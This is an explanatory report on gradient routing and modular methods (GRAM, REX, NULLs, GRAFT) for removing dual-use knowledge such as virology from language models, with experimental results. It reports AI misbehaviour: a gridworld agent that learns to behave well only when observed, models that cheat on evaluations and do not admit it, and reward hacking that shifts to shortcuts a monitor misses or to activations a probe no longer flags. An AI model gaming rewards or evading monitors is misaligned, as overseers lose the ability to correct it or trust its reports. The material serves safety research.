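Routing can also separate behaviours. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a five-by-five grid in which two squares, Diamond and Ghost, end the episode. They wanted the agent to go to Diamond and avoid Ghost, but in most episodes they could see only that it had reached one of the two, not which. The agent could see in advance which squares were under observation, so it could learn to behave as they wanted only when observed.

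The agent's network had two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either square earned the same reward. When the researchers could see which square the agent had reached, only the expert for that square learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. Otherwise, the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers fixed the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

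With 5% of squares observed, this agent did about as well as agents trained by two other methods with six times as much observation. One method punished observed visits to Ghost and rewarded all other visits to Ghost or Diamond. Its agent learned to avoid Ghost when observed and to go there when unobserved if Ghost was closer than Diamond. The other method discarded every episode with an unknown ending, and its agent failed to learn the best route to Diamond when less than 40% of squares were observed.

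The routed agent would still walk into Ghost if it lay on the shortest path to Diamond. Turning off the Ghost expert stopped the agent from seeking Ghost, but the Diamond expert had not learned to avoid it. Cloud and colleagues expect a related problem in realistic settings. Defending a computer system and attacking one require similar skills, so a developer might have to isolate the inclination to attack rather than the ability. After that part is deleted, the rest of the network may have to act in situations the deleted part used to handle, and it may not act sensibly. A later method, GRAFT, applies routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through an unintended shortcut.

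### Removing Spanish when some labels are missing

Shilov and colleagues tested whether selective gradient masking could remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each of the model's 12 layers, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units, about 3% of each. They labelled a quarter of the English stories as retain data and left the rest unlabelled. They first labelled every Spanish story, then moved a growing share of them into the unlabelled group.

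Deleting parameters can raise the loss merely because the model now assigns tiny probabilities to Spanish words, in which case a small adjustment could restore much of its ability. The researchers therefore fitted one correction for each token in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. These corrections repair this kind of damage but can't restore lost knowledge of grammar or meaning.

Filtering got worse quickly, even when it missed only a few Spanish stories. Selective gradient masking got worse much more slowly and removed more Spanish than either filtering or the 2024 version of gradient routing at every rate of missing labels the researchers tried. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter. But the model trained with it learned English more slowly, and its final loss on English was about what the model with the 99% filter had reached after 80%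 of its training.

Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with many simulated classifiers, some of which also mislabelled English stories as Spanish. Routing's advantage was greatest when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish stories. Filtering matched routing only when the classifier caught all of them. Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging forget data usually lets it catch more, but it then also flags more harmless text, which filtering throws away.

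### Absorption

Knowledge from unlabelled forget data tends to collect in the parameters already set aside for that kind of data. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In their explanation, training on labelled examples builds useful features in the forget parameters. Those features are also active on unlabelled examples of the same kind, where they improve the network's predictions. Since less error remains, the other parameters have less to learn.

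Suppose a toy model outputs $r+f$, where $r$ is a retain parameter and $f$ a forget parameter. Both start at 0, and the correct output is 1. Each training step adds half of the current error to every parameter that is free to change. Three labelled examples, which update only $f$, raise it to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The error is then only 0.125, so an unlabelled example adds 0.0625 to each parameter. After the developer deletes $f$, the model outputs 0.0625.

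With filtering, the network never trains on the three labelled examples. The error is still 1 when the unlabelled example arrives, so that example raises $r$ to 0.5, eight times as much as with gradient routing. Filtering therefore removes the examples that would have limited how much the unlabelled data changes the rest of the network. But if the unlabelled example came first in the toy model, it would raise $r$ to 0.5 under either method. Some knowledge may therefore reach the retain parameters early in training, before the forget parameters have learned much.

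The forget parameters must also be active when the network processes unlabelled text. In the forest-story experiment, Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only that expert. The forget expert did not run on the unlabelled forest stories, so it couldn't reduce the error on them, and the retain expert learned them instead. Deleting the forget expert then removed nothing unless every forest story was labelled.

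Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in the bilingual model. They ran test stories through the trained network without masking and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters. They divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters so that the two groups could be compared fairly. Spanish stories would mostly change the forget parameters and English stories the retain parameters, as expected if absorption had occurred.

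The pattern was much weaker in the retain parameters, where English stories caused only slightly larger changes than Spanish ones. The size of the changes from Spanish stories doesn't show whether they would have taught the model any Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the gradients matters too. The model had also been trained with every Spanish story labelled, so the measurement shows which parameters an unlabelled story would mainly change once the split exists. It is weaker evidence about how the split forms when labels are missing from the start.

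According to the forum post, the forget parameters also need enough capacity to hold the dangerous knowledge, since anything that doesn't fit will end up elsewhere. One commenter on the post expected knowledge to spread in another way, because gradients that flow back through the forget parameters would train earlier layers on the same material. Selective gradient masking prevents this for labelled data by discarding those layers' gradients. For unlabelled data, researchers can only find out how much gets through by measuring it.

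### How much leaks, and what happens in larger models

Shilov and colleagues measure leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to match the routed model's Spanish after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the routed model saw. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After deletion, the routed model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so leakage was $0.965/144$, or about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is always 100%, because a filtered model learns from each unlabelled token as an ordinary model would.

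Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it was between 0.5% and 2% when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Every model set aside 64 units in each feed-forward layer as forget parameters, so their share of the layer fell from 64 in 512 to 64 in 2,048 as the models grew. The fall in leakage therefore wasn't due to forget parameters taking up more of the larger models.

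The trend is encouraging, but it could come from larger models, more training, or both. The largest model trained for about eight times as many steps as the smallest, so it also saw far more labelled Spanish. Leakage is also measured as a proportion, so a model that sees eight times as much unlabelled Spanish and leaks an eighth of the former share still leaks the same amount. The amount could matter more than the proportion, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a roughly constant number of malicious training examples is enough to influence models of very different sizes.

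Spanish is also unusually easy to isolate because its words and grammar differ so much from those of English. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible would overlap far more with the rest of biology. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) have since applied gradient routing to models with 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

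In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Wikipedia's topic classifier supplied the labels. Articles about biology made up 3.7% of the text, and a tenth of the other articles served as labelled retain data. The researchers set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. They added no labelling errors because the real labels already had gaps. For example, an article about a disease may be labelled as medicine but still explain a good deal of biology.

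They compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each one into a penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A model with a 38% penalty is only as good as an ordinary one trained with 62% of the computation.

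| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95–96% | 95–96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

A high number is good in the first row and bad in the other two. Shilov and colleagues give routing's penalty on general knowledge as 6% in some places and 5% in others. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because all the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered models spent more of those steps on other subjects. A developer choosing between routing and a weak filter should therefore compare their effective computation, which is about 0.95 times the ordinary model's for routing and 1.10 times for the filter, so routing's is about 14% lower.

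Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge while keeping more medicine and chemistry than the strict filter did. The weak filter kept much more medicine and chemistry, but it also left more biology. Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints from each model's training. At any given loss on the neighbouring subjects or on general knowledge, the model trained with selective gradient masking retained less biology than the others. The result was similar when they removed military history and warfare instead.

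Still, both filters had already removed nearly everything by this measure, and Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might be practical in such a case. They argue that a few missed articles could matter more for larger models, which learn more from each example, but they did not test this here.

The choice of which gradients to mask made a large difference. At the end of training, the 2024 version of gradient routing had about the same losses as a weakly filtered model that had completed only 20% of its training. When Shilov and colleagues let biology articles update the outgoing weights of the retain units, the model's general knowledge improved, but the overall trade-off became worse than that of either filter.

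### Relearning the biology

To test whether the knowledge was gone or merely suppressed, Shilov and colleagues trained each model on half biology articles and half other articles until it was as good at biology as the ordinary model. One of the models had been treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* to remove hazardous knowledge from finished models.

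RMU fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text and leave them alone elsewhere. For one chosen layer, it minimizes

$$L=\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_f)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x_r)-h_{\text{old}}(x_r)\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ are the layer's activations before and after the treatment, $x_f$ is a token of forget data and $x_r$ is a token of retain data. The vector $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $c$ sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless pattern, which later layers can't use. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values.

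In ordinary use, RMU works well. When Li and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Its score on a broad knowledge test fell by only one point, although it lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. But RMU's effects reversed quickly in the test by Shilov and colleagues.

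| Method | Biology tokens needed to match the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Wikipedia contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the routed model had to train on the equivalent of two thirds of that to catch up. RMU changes weights in only three layers, so most of the weights that stored biology knowledge were probably still intact, and the RMU model only had to undo the scrambling.

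Selective gradient masking was thus about seven times as resistant as RMU, but no more resistant than strict filtering and only slightly more than weak filtering. Some of its resistance could have come from being a slightly worse model. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general knowledge was about the same as the routed model's. The routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, but it improved faster at first, which suggests that part of the knowledge had been easy to recover.

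These tests measured loss on encyclopedia articles because the models were too small to be tested meaningfully on dangerous capabilities. They also assume that an attacker has to train the knowledge back in. Shilov and colleagues expect that an attacker could get around the removal by putting the missing information in the prompt, as researchers have already found with filtered models.

Some developers might want to keep the forget parameters for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers, and delete them for everyone else. The version of the Wikipedia model that removed biology best was poorly suited to this. It had an 85% penalty on biology even with its forget parameters in place, because the labelled articles had updated only a small part of the network. Shilov and colleagues then set aside more units and let biology articles update some of the shared weights. This reduced the penalty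 before deletion to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. Later methods such as GRAM and REX use removable modules for the same purpose.

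## Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

A developer could serve every customer with a single model that has removable modules, provided that it works well with and without each one. Vaccine researchers could get the model with its virology module, and everyone else could get it without. The developer could instead train one model with virology papers and another without them, but four sensitive subjects allow sixteen combinations, and nobody is likely to train a leading model sixteen times.

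Three methods from 2026 try to achieve this. GRAM builds removable parts into a model from the start of training, REX adds them to a finished mixture-of-experts model, and NULLs gives each document or group of documents its own removable set of units.

### Which parts learn from which text

Roland and colleagues developed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, and published the method in July 2026. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside the feed-forward block in every layer, one for each dual-use subject, and the small blocks for one subject together form its module. With four subjects, the combined output in each layer is

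$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_{i=1}^{4}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activity that enters the blocks, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the ordinary block, and $E_i$ is the small block for subject $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 when that module is on and 0 when it is off. The label on the text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards, so there is no router. Since each of the four modules can be on or off, one training run yields $2^4=16$ configurations.

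| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Shared network and virology module | Virology module always, shared network some of the time |
| General text | Shared network, sometimes with one random module | Everything that runs |

The shared network is everything outside the modules, including the attention layers. In the main experiments, it learned from half of the dual-use batches. Knowledge of virology therefore isn't completely confined to its module, and the developer has to choose how much of it may spread into the shared network.

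### Compute ratio

Where Shilov and colleagues converted losses into penalties, Roland and colleagues report the share of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss on a subject. They call it the compute ratio:

$$\text{CR}=\frac{s(\ell_{\text{model}})}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

The function $s(\ell)$ gives the training step at which an ordinary model, trained on all the data, reached the loss $\ell$. The numerator is $s$ at the tested model's loss, and the denominator is $s$ at the ordinary model's final loss. Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and at step 7,000 it predicted virology papers as well as a GRAM model does with its virology module off. The compute ratio is then 0.7, a penalty of 30%. The researchers read the steps off a smooth curve fitted to the ordinary model's loss during training. They can extend this curve past the final step, so a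 model that does better than the finished ordinary one scores above 1.

A model that has never seen a virology paper still scores well above 0 at predicting the words in one, because it knows grammar and general science. The fair target for removal is therefore the score of a model trained on filtered data.

The compute ratio can measure the tradeoff in the developer's choice. In tests on children's stories with removable topics, Roland and colleagues varied how often the shared network learned from those topics. When it never did, the ratio was 0.90 for other stories and 0.69 for removed topics. When it always did, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 0.89, meaning that general ability improved but removal was weaker.

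Running a random module on some of the general text also keeps modules from hurting performance on general stories when they are switched on. Without this step, switching on a module lowered the ratio for general stories from 0.98 to 0.87, because the module had never processed such stories. But when a module ran on every general story, the shared network came to depend on having one, and its ratio fell to 0.79 with all the modules off. Settings in between worked well with modules on or off.

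### From children's stories to virology papers

In the first full comparison, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories. They gave four of the 48 topics, including alien encounters, a module each. They also tried to restore the removed topics by fine-tuning each model on 128 passages per topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
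|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Data filtering required five separate models, one for each combination tested. GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to spread its predictions evenly over all possible words when it reads unwanted text. Later fine-tuning almost completely reversed its effect.

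One sample story begins with a boy named Samuel hearing a strange whirring noise outside his home before dawn. The GRAM model continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. Both versions were about equally fluent. The second shows why the ratio for removed topics stays as high as 0.77, since a model can write much of an alien story without knowledge of aliens.

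The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and more realistic data. The general text was 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The data also included about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. The researchers included scientific papers in the general text so that a module couldn't gain an advantage just by learning how papers are formatted.

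GRAM again roughly matched filtering on general, kept and removed subjects, and used a fifth of the training computation needed for five filtered models. With the virology module on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens of a removed subject restored little more in GRAM than in the filtered models, but it reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. In a few sample sentences, switching off a module made the model worse mainly at predicting specialist words such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly affected its predictions of the ordinary words around them. The switch can also be set between 0 and 1 to give partial access to a subject without affecting general ability.

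### Seven sizes of model

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size. Filtering and GRAM both removed knowledge more effectively in larger models, compared with an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers suspect that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones gain more from specialist papers and so lose more without them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same trend for a method that filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. This method made learning the unwanted subject 7,000 times less efficient in models with 1.8 billion parameters.

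That effect is far larger than GRAM's. In a separate test of a model with 200 million parameters, GRAM's ratio for removed subjects was 0.69, or a factor of about 1.4. The two figures come from different subjects and model sizes. The small share of dual-use text in GRAM's data, 1% in total, may also have limited the ordinary model's advantage.

The trend is less reassuring in absolute terms. Roland and colleagues point out that a larger model with a subject removed still predicts texts on that subject better than a smaller one does. It falls further behind an ordinary model of its own size only because the ordinary model improves faster. Absolute performance matters here because someone who wants to misuse a model will care about what it can do rather than how it compares with a version they can't use.

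Larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but part of this comes from the test's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which was roughly a fifth of the smallest model's training text on that subject and about 0.2% of the largest model's. An attacker given more tokens for larger models might recover more.

The evidence for GRAM is weakest for the largest models because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score with the module on was unexpectedly high, which they attribute to a change in procedure. In the smaller models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules when the software combined several batches into one update, and the researchers had compensated by showing the models the dual-use text three or four times as often. For the 5-billion-parameter model,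 they fixed the leak but kept the extra repetition.

### Where LoRA adapters do as well

A simpler way to get removable parts is to train a model on general text alone, freeze it, and then train a separate LoRA adapter for each dual-use subject. Removing an adapter returns the model to its original state. Roland and colleagues made each adapter the same size as a GRAM module and kept total training computation the same.

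In the 800-million-parameter experiment and at all seven sizes, the adapters did about as well as GRAM. The adapters also isolate knowledge more strictly if the labels are complete, because the frozen model never trains on dual-use text. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, with GRAM's leak fixed, the adapters had a ratio of 0.61 on removed subjects and GRAM had 0.69. GRAM was better on general text (0.99 against 0.94) and on kept subjects (1.11 against 0.90).

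The training schedule seems to matter more than the design of the removable part. When the researchers built GRAM with adapters in place of its small blocks, the results barely changed. They think the adapters benefited from having so little dual-use text to learn and could do worse than the blocks if there were much more of it.

GRAM did have an advantage over adapters when modules for several subjects were on at once. With all four modules on, its virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, although the modules had never run together in training. With all four adapters on, the model got worse at every kind of text. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. Their published results cover six of the sixteen configurations (no modules, each module alone, and all four), so no one has reported how well pairs and triples work.

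GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers hid the labels of half the training text, in a test on models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights learned virology from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM instead ran and trained every module on the unlabelled text. Its ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both other methods, though its ratio for general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The likely reason is absorption, which Shilov and colleagues had studied in their work on removing Spanish.

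To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to shrink each module from about 10% of the ordinary feed-forward block to 1.25%. They also leave open what happens when labelling errors follow a pattern. A real classifier would probably miss the papers that look least like typical virology, and the virology module might not respond strongly to them either.

### What GRAM still lacks

So far, GRAM has been used only to train raw text predictors. Turning one into an assistant requires instruction tuning, which means training it on examples of instructions and good responses. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this stage would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules, and they list finding a suitable method as future work. They also measured only how well the models predict text, which may not show whether a model could help someone carry out a laboratory procedure.

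Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models used GRAM at the time of publication, and that the company was unsure whether any would. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for either GRAM or filtering to separate them.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

GRAM requires training from scratch, so it can't be applied to existing models. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory introduced REX ("relocating into removable experts") in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. REX starts from a mixture-of-experts model that has already been trained. The researchers tested it on three open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. In Qwen3.5, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts, and the router selects eight of them for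 each token.

REX first expands the model by copying the experts in each layer whose share of tokens from hazardous text most exceeds their share from general text. Suppose the router sends expert A 12% of biology tokens and 11% of general tokens, and sends expert B 6% and 1%. Expert A handles more biology, but REX copies expert B because the difference is larger, at 5 points compared with 1. REX makes eight copies per layer and scales down the originals, by half in the biology experiment on Qwen3.5, so that they compete less with their copies.

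The next stage trains the model on hazardous and general text with selective gradient masking. The new experts serve as the forget parameters and the original ones as the retain parameters, so the model can't use the new experts on general text. The router trains on both kinds of text, and everything else stays frozen.

Two additional losses teach the router to separate the two kinds of text. The mass loss concerns $\bar z$, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts:

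$$L_{\text{mass}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_h\max(0,\;0.75-\bar z) & \text{on hazardous text}\\ \lambda_s\max(0,\;\bar z-0.02) & \text{on general text}\end{cases}$$

These are the limits for Qwen3.5, where $\lambda_h$ is 6. If the new experts get only 60% of the weight on a batch of biology text, the penalty is $6\times0.15=0.9$, and it disappears once they get 75%. The rank loss applies to general text. It pushes the score of every new expert below that of the eighth-best original expert, so that the router wouldn't choose a new one even without the mask. This matters because the mask exists only during training, and in ordinary use the router can choose any expert.

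Training raised the new experts' share of the routing weight on biology text from 17–27% to 65–76% across the three models. It moved the knowledge partly by making the original experts forget it. In four of the six experiments, including both on Qwen3.5, the new experts' weights stayed fixed during this stage, so they kept what they had inherited from the originals, while the originals trained only on general text.

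Finally, Jin and colleagues remove the new experts and apply RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on hazardous text, to some of the remaining experts. They can then reattach the new experts to make a full model for trusted users.

### How much the excision does

On Qwen3.5, the full model scored 80.8% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing would score 25%. Without the new experts, it scored 32.4%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, fell only from 80.1% to 77.2%.

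However, the original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure reduced accuracy by 5.2 points. More than half of that loss came from ten subjects in biology and health, where accuracy fell from 86.9% to 66.9%. Accuracy across the other subjects fell by 2.7 points. A medical student would notice the difference between the public model and the original, though most users might not.

Jin and colleagues tested each step separately and then fine-tuned most of the resulting models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with life-science material removed. The table gives Qwen3.5's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

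| Procedure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Excision only | 62.9% | Not reported |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Excision and RMU, fine-tuned without the new experts | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Excision and RMU, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, then excised again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Before fine-tuning, most of the drop in score comes from RMU, which lowers it by 41.6 points on its own. Excision alone lowers it by 20.3 points, and the two together lower it by 50.8. The drop of 48.4 points is between models whose remaining experts had already been through RMU. Before that step, cutting out the new experts lowered the score by only 18.9 points, because the rest of the model still held much of the same knowledge. The new experts were sufficient for good answers, but they became necessary only after RMU had disabled that knowledge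 in the rest of the model.

A control experiment on Intern-S2 confirms that it matters which experts are removed. Removing the new experts lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. Both removals had the same effect on MMLU.

Fine-tuning reverses the order of importance, making excision matter more than RMU. The model that had only been through RMU recovered almost completely. So did a separately tuned version of RMU, the strongest of the nine existing unlearning methods compared with REX, which rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. The excised model fine-tuned without its new experts rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the score for excision alone. Fine-tuning had apparently undone the scrambling but could not restore the knowledge stored in the missing experts. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, though Gemma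 4 recovered less.

REX's best result, a rise from 32.4% to only 42.8%, depends on keeping the new experts attached during fine-tuning. The router still sends biology-related text to them, so they absorb much of what the model relearns, and the developer removes them again before release. People who download the public model can't do this because they don't have those experts, so their own fine-tuning is closer to the case that ended at 63.0%. Jin and colleagues emphasize that users routinely fine-tune open models after release, so 63.0% is the more relevant figure for that risk. Even that figure comes from fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and they report no test in which an attacker deliberately trained the model on hazardous biology.

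The results varied between models and subjects. Under the developer's procedure, biology scores rose from 29.6% to 55.0% for Intern-S2 and from 33.6% to 41.3% for Gemma 4. Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score stayed near chance, at 27.3%, but the original model had scored only 57.6%, so there was less to remove. Still, REX has been through instruction tuning, which GRAM has not, and its models were several times larger.

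### Removable units for six million articles

GRAM and REX both require someone to decide in advance which few subjects are dangerous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) describes a method that can handle millions of separate sources. In these models, called NULLs, each feed-forward layer has a shared backbone of units that always run and a pool of "sink" units that run only for certain sources. In the paper's billion-parameter model of Wikipedia, the backbone has 500 units and the pool has 8,000. Each of about six million articles uses 100 units from the pool, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title.

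Two articles share only 1.25 sink units on average ($100\times100/8000$). Facts that appear in a single article tend to end up in its sinks, because updates from other articles disturb those units much less often than they disturb the backbone. As with absorption, the backbone then has little left to learn, but NULLs doesn't need gradient masks. Facts that appear in many articles end up in the backbone.

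To make the model forget an article, Ghosal and colleagues ran it with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model then lost facts found only in the target article and kept those that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the target article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. The model with sinks averaged 56.0% accuracy on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer.

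Keeping facts that appear in many documents is right for a copyright request but wrong for a dangerous subject, which many documents may describe. In a second experiment, closer to that problem, the researchers sorted web pages into 5,000 clusters by meaning and treated the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster. With the books' sinks turned off, the model predicted the books no better than a model that had never trained on them, and it relearned them no faster. An ordinary unlearning method lost its effect within 10 steps of fine-tuning.

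In these tests the sinks were unused but still present. For a public release, the developer would have to set them to zero permanently, since anyone with the weights could otherwise switch them on again. In the Wikipedia model, each sink unit serves about 75,000 articles, so deleting one article's sinks would slightly damage many others, and the damage from thousands of deletions could add up. Ghosal and colleagues also note that knowledge is hard to remove if it doesn't match a source defined before training.

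### Could a capable model work the knowledge out again?

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still be able to obtain it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that models trained without biological-threat material could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* adds that none of the defences tested withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. A commenter there suggested that even without documents, a model with no stored instructions for building a bomb might infer them when asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly.

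In the online discussion of GRAM by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, someone also asked whether removal would still be useful once models can keep learning and re-derive what they are missing. One reply was that it would, for two reasons. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for people who feed in large amounts of virology text and step in before the model produces anything dangerous. Also, a model that has to read millions of tokens before it can answer uses far more computation than one that already has the knowledge.

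The first reason doesn't apply to models that anyone can download, since nobody monitors their use. For models on a company's servers, removal makes misuse easier to detect. An unmodified model might reveal a dangerous answer in one short exchange, whereas a model that has to be taught the subject first leaves a much longer record, so a monitor might catch re-derivation even if it would miss the short exchange. The second reason applies to both kinds of model, though it will weaken as computation gets cheaper and models need less material to learn from.

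The objection is probably more serious for some subjects than for others. Some facts in virology can be discovered only by experiment, not by reasoning alone. But a sufficiently skilled reader can find a flaw in a computer program by studying its code. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers about security, networks and operating systems, while the shared network was trained in general programming on 2.4 billion tokens of code. Switching off the module would not remove that programming skill, and a strong enough programmer can find flaws without having read the papers.

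## Separating reward hacking during reinforcement learning

GRAM, REX and NULLs remove knowledge, and a developer can label the texts that contain it before training starts. Labelling is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts at a task. A program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model scores highly without doing what the developer wanted. Gradient routing might confine this behavior to a removable part of the model, as it did for the gridworld agent, if at least some of the bad attempts can be identified.

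*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The true reward measures what the developer wants, while the proxy reward is what the program calculates. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the model may behave in any way, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant. A model can't learn anything from a constant reward, so in practice developers have to expect loopholes.

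*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model checked for cheating on cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, so developers need a separate monitor to read the attempts.

### Penalties and blind spots

If training subtracts reward from every attempt a monitor flags, which is the obvious way to use one, the model can learn to use shortcuts the monitor misses. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and earns 1 when it does, and two shortcuts always earn 1. The monitor always flags the first shortcut and never the second, and a flagged attempt earns −1 instead. The average reward is then −1 for the first shortcut, 0.4 for honest attempts and 1 for the second shortcut. Training therefore moves the model to the second shortcut, and the monitor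 stops flagging attempts even though the reward hacking continues.

A monitor with random errors would do better. If it missed one hack in ten regardless of type, each type of hack would earn an average reward of $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-1)=-0.8$, and honest work would earn the highest reward.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found this difference in practice in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with a loophole, ten times for each setting. Some runs used penalties from a language model that read the answers, and others from a probe, a small detector that reads the model's activations. Most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time, but erred at random, worked at least as well as these realistic monitors.

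The runs with a probe suggest how monitoring a region of a network could fail. The model first learned hacks that the probe already missed. Later its activations shifted, so that the probe gave lower scores to hacks it would once have caught. Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalizing them prevented that shift, but some of the runs still ended in hacking.

Realistic monitors are likely to make systematic errors. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as detectors on examples from six sources, and the best were right about 93% of the time. But the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long records of models using tools than on the other examples.

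### How GRAFT works

In October 2026, Ward, Hu and colleagues introduced GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning) in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. GRAFT uses the monitor to decide which parameters to update on an attempt, and does not change the reward.

The method starts from a finished model and freezes its weights. It then adds two small groups of new neurons to the feed-forward block in every layer, so that the block's output becomes

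$$\text{MLP}(x)+g_R(x)+g_F(x)$$

Here $\text{MLP}(x)$ is the output of the original block, $g_R$ is the retain adapter, which the developer will keep, and $g_F$ is the forget adapter, which the developer will delete. Both adapters start with no effect on the output. Together they add about 0.7% to the size of the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Attempt | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
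| Main task, not flagged | Frozen model and both adapters | Both adapters |
| Main task, flagged | Frozen model and both adapters | Forget adapter only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Frozen model and retain adapter | Retain adapter only |

The anchor task is a similar task, ideally one without loopholes. Like the labelled retain data in selective gradient masking, it prepares the model to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes after training.

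Unflagged attempts play the part of unlabelled text in that method, so some of what the monitor misses can leak into the retain adapter.

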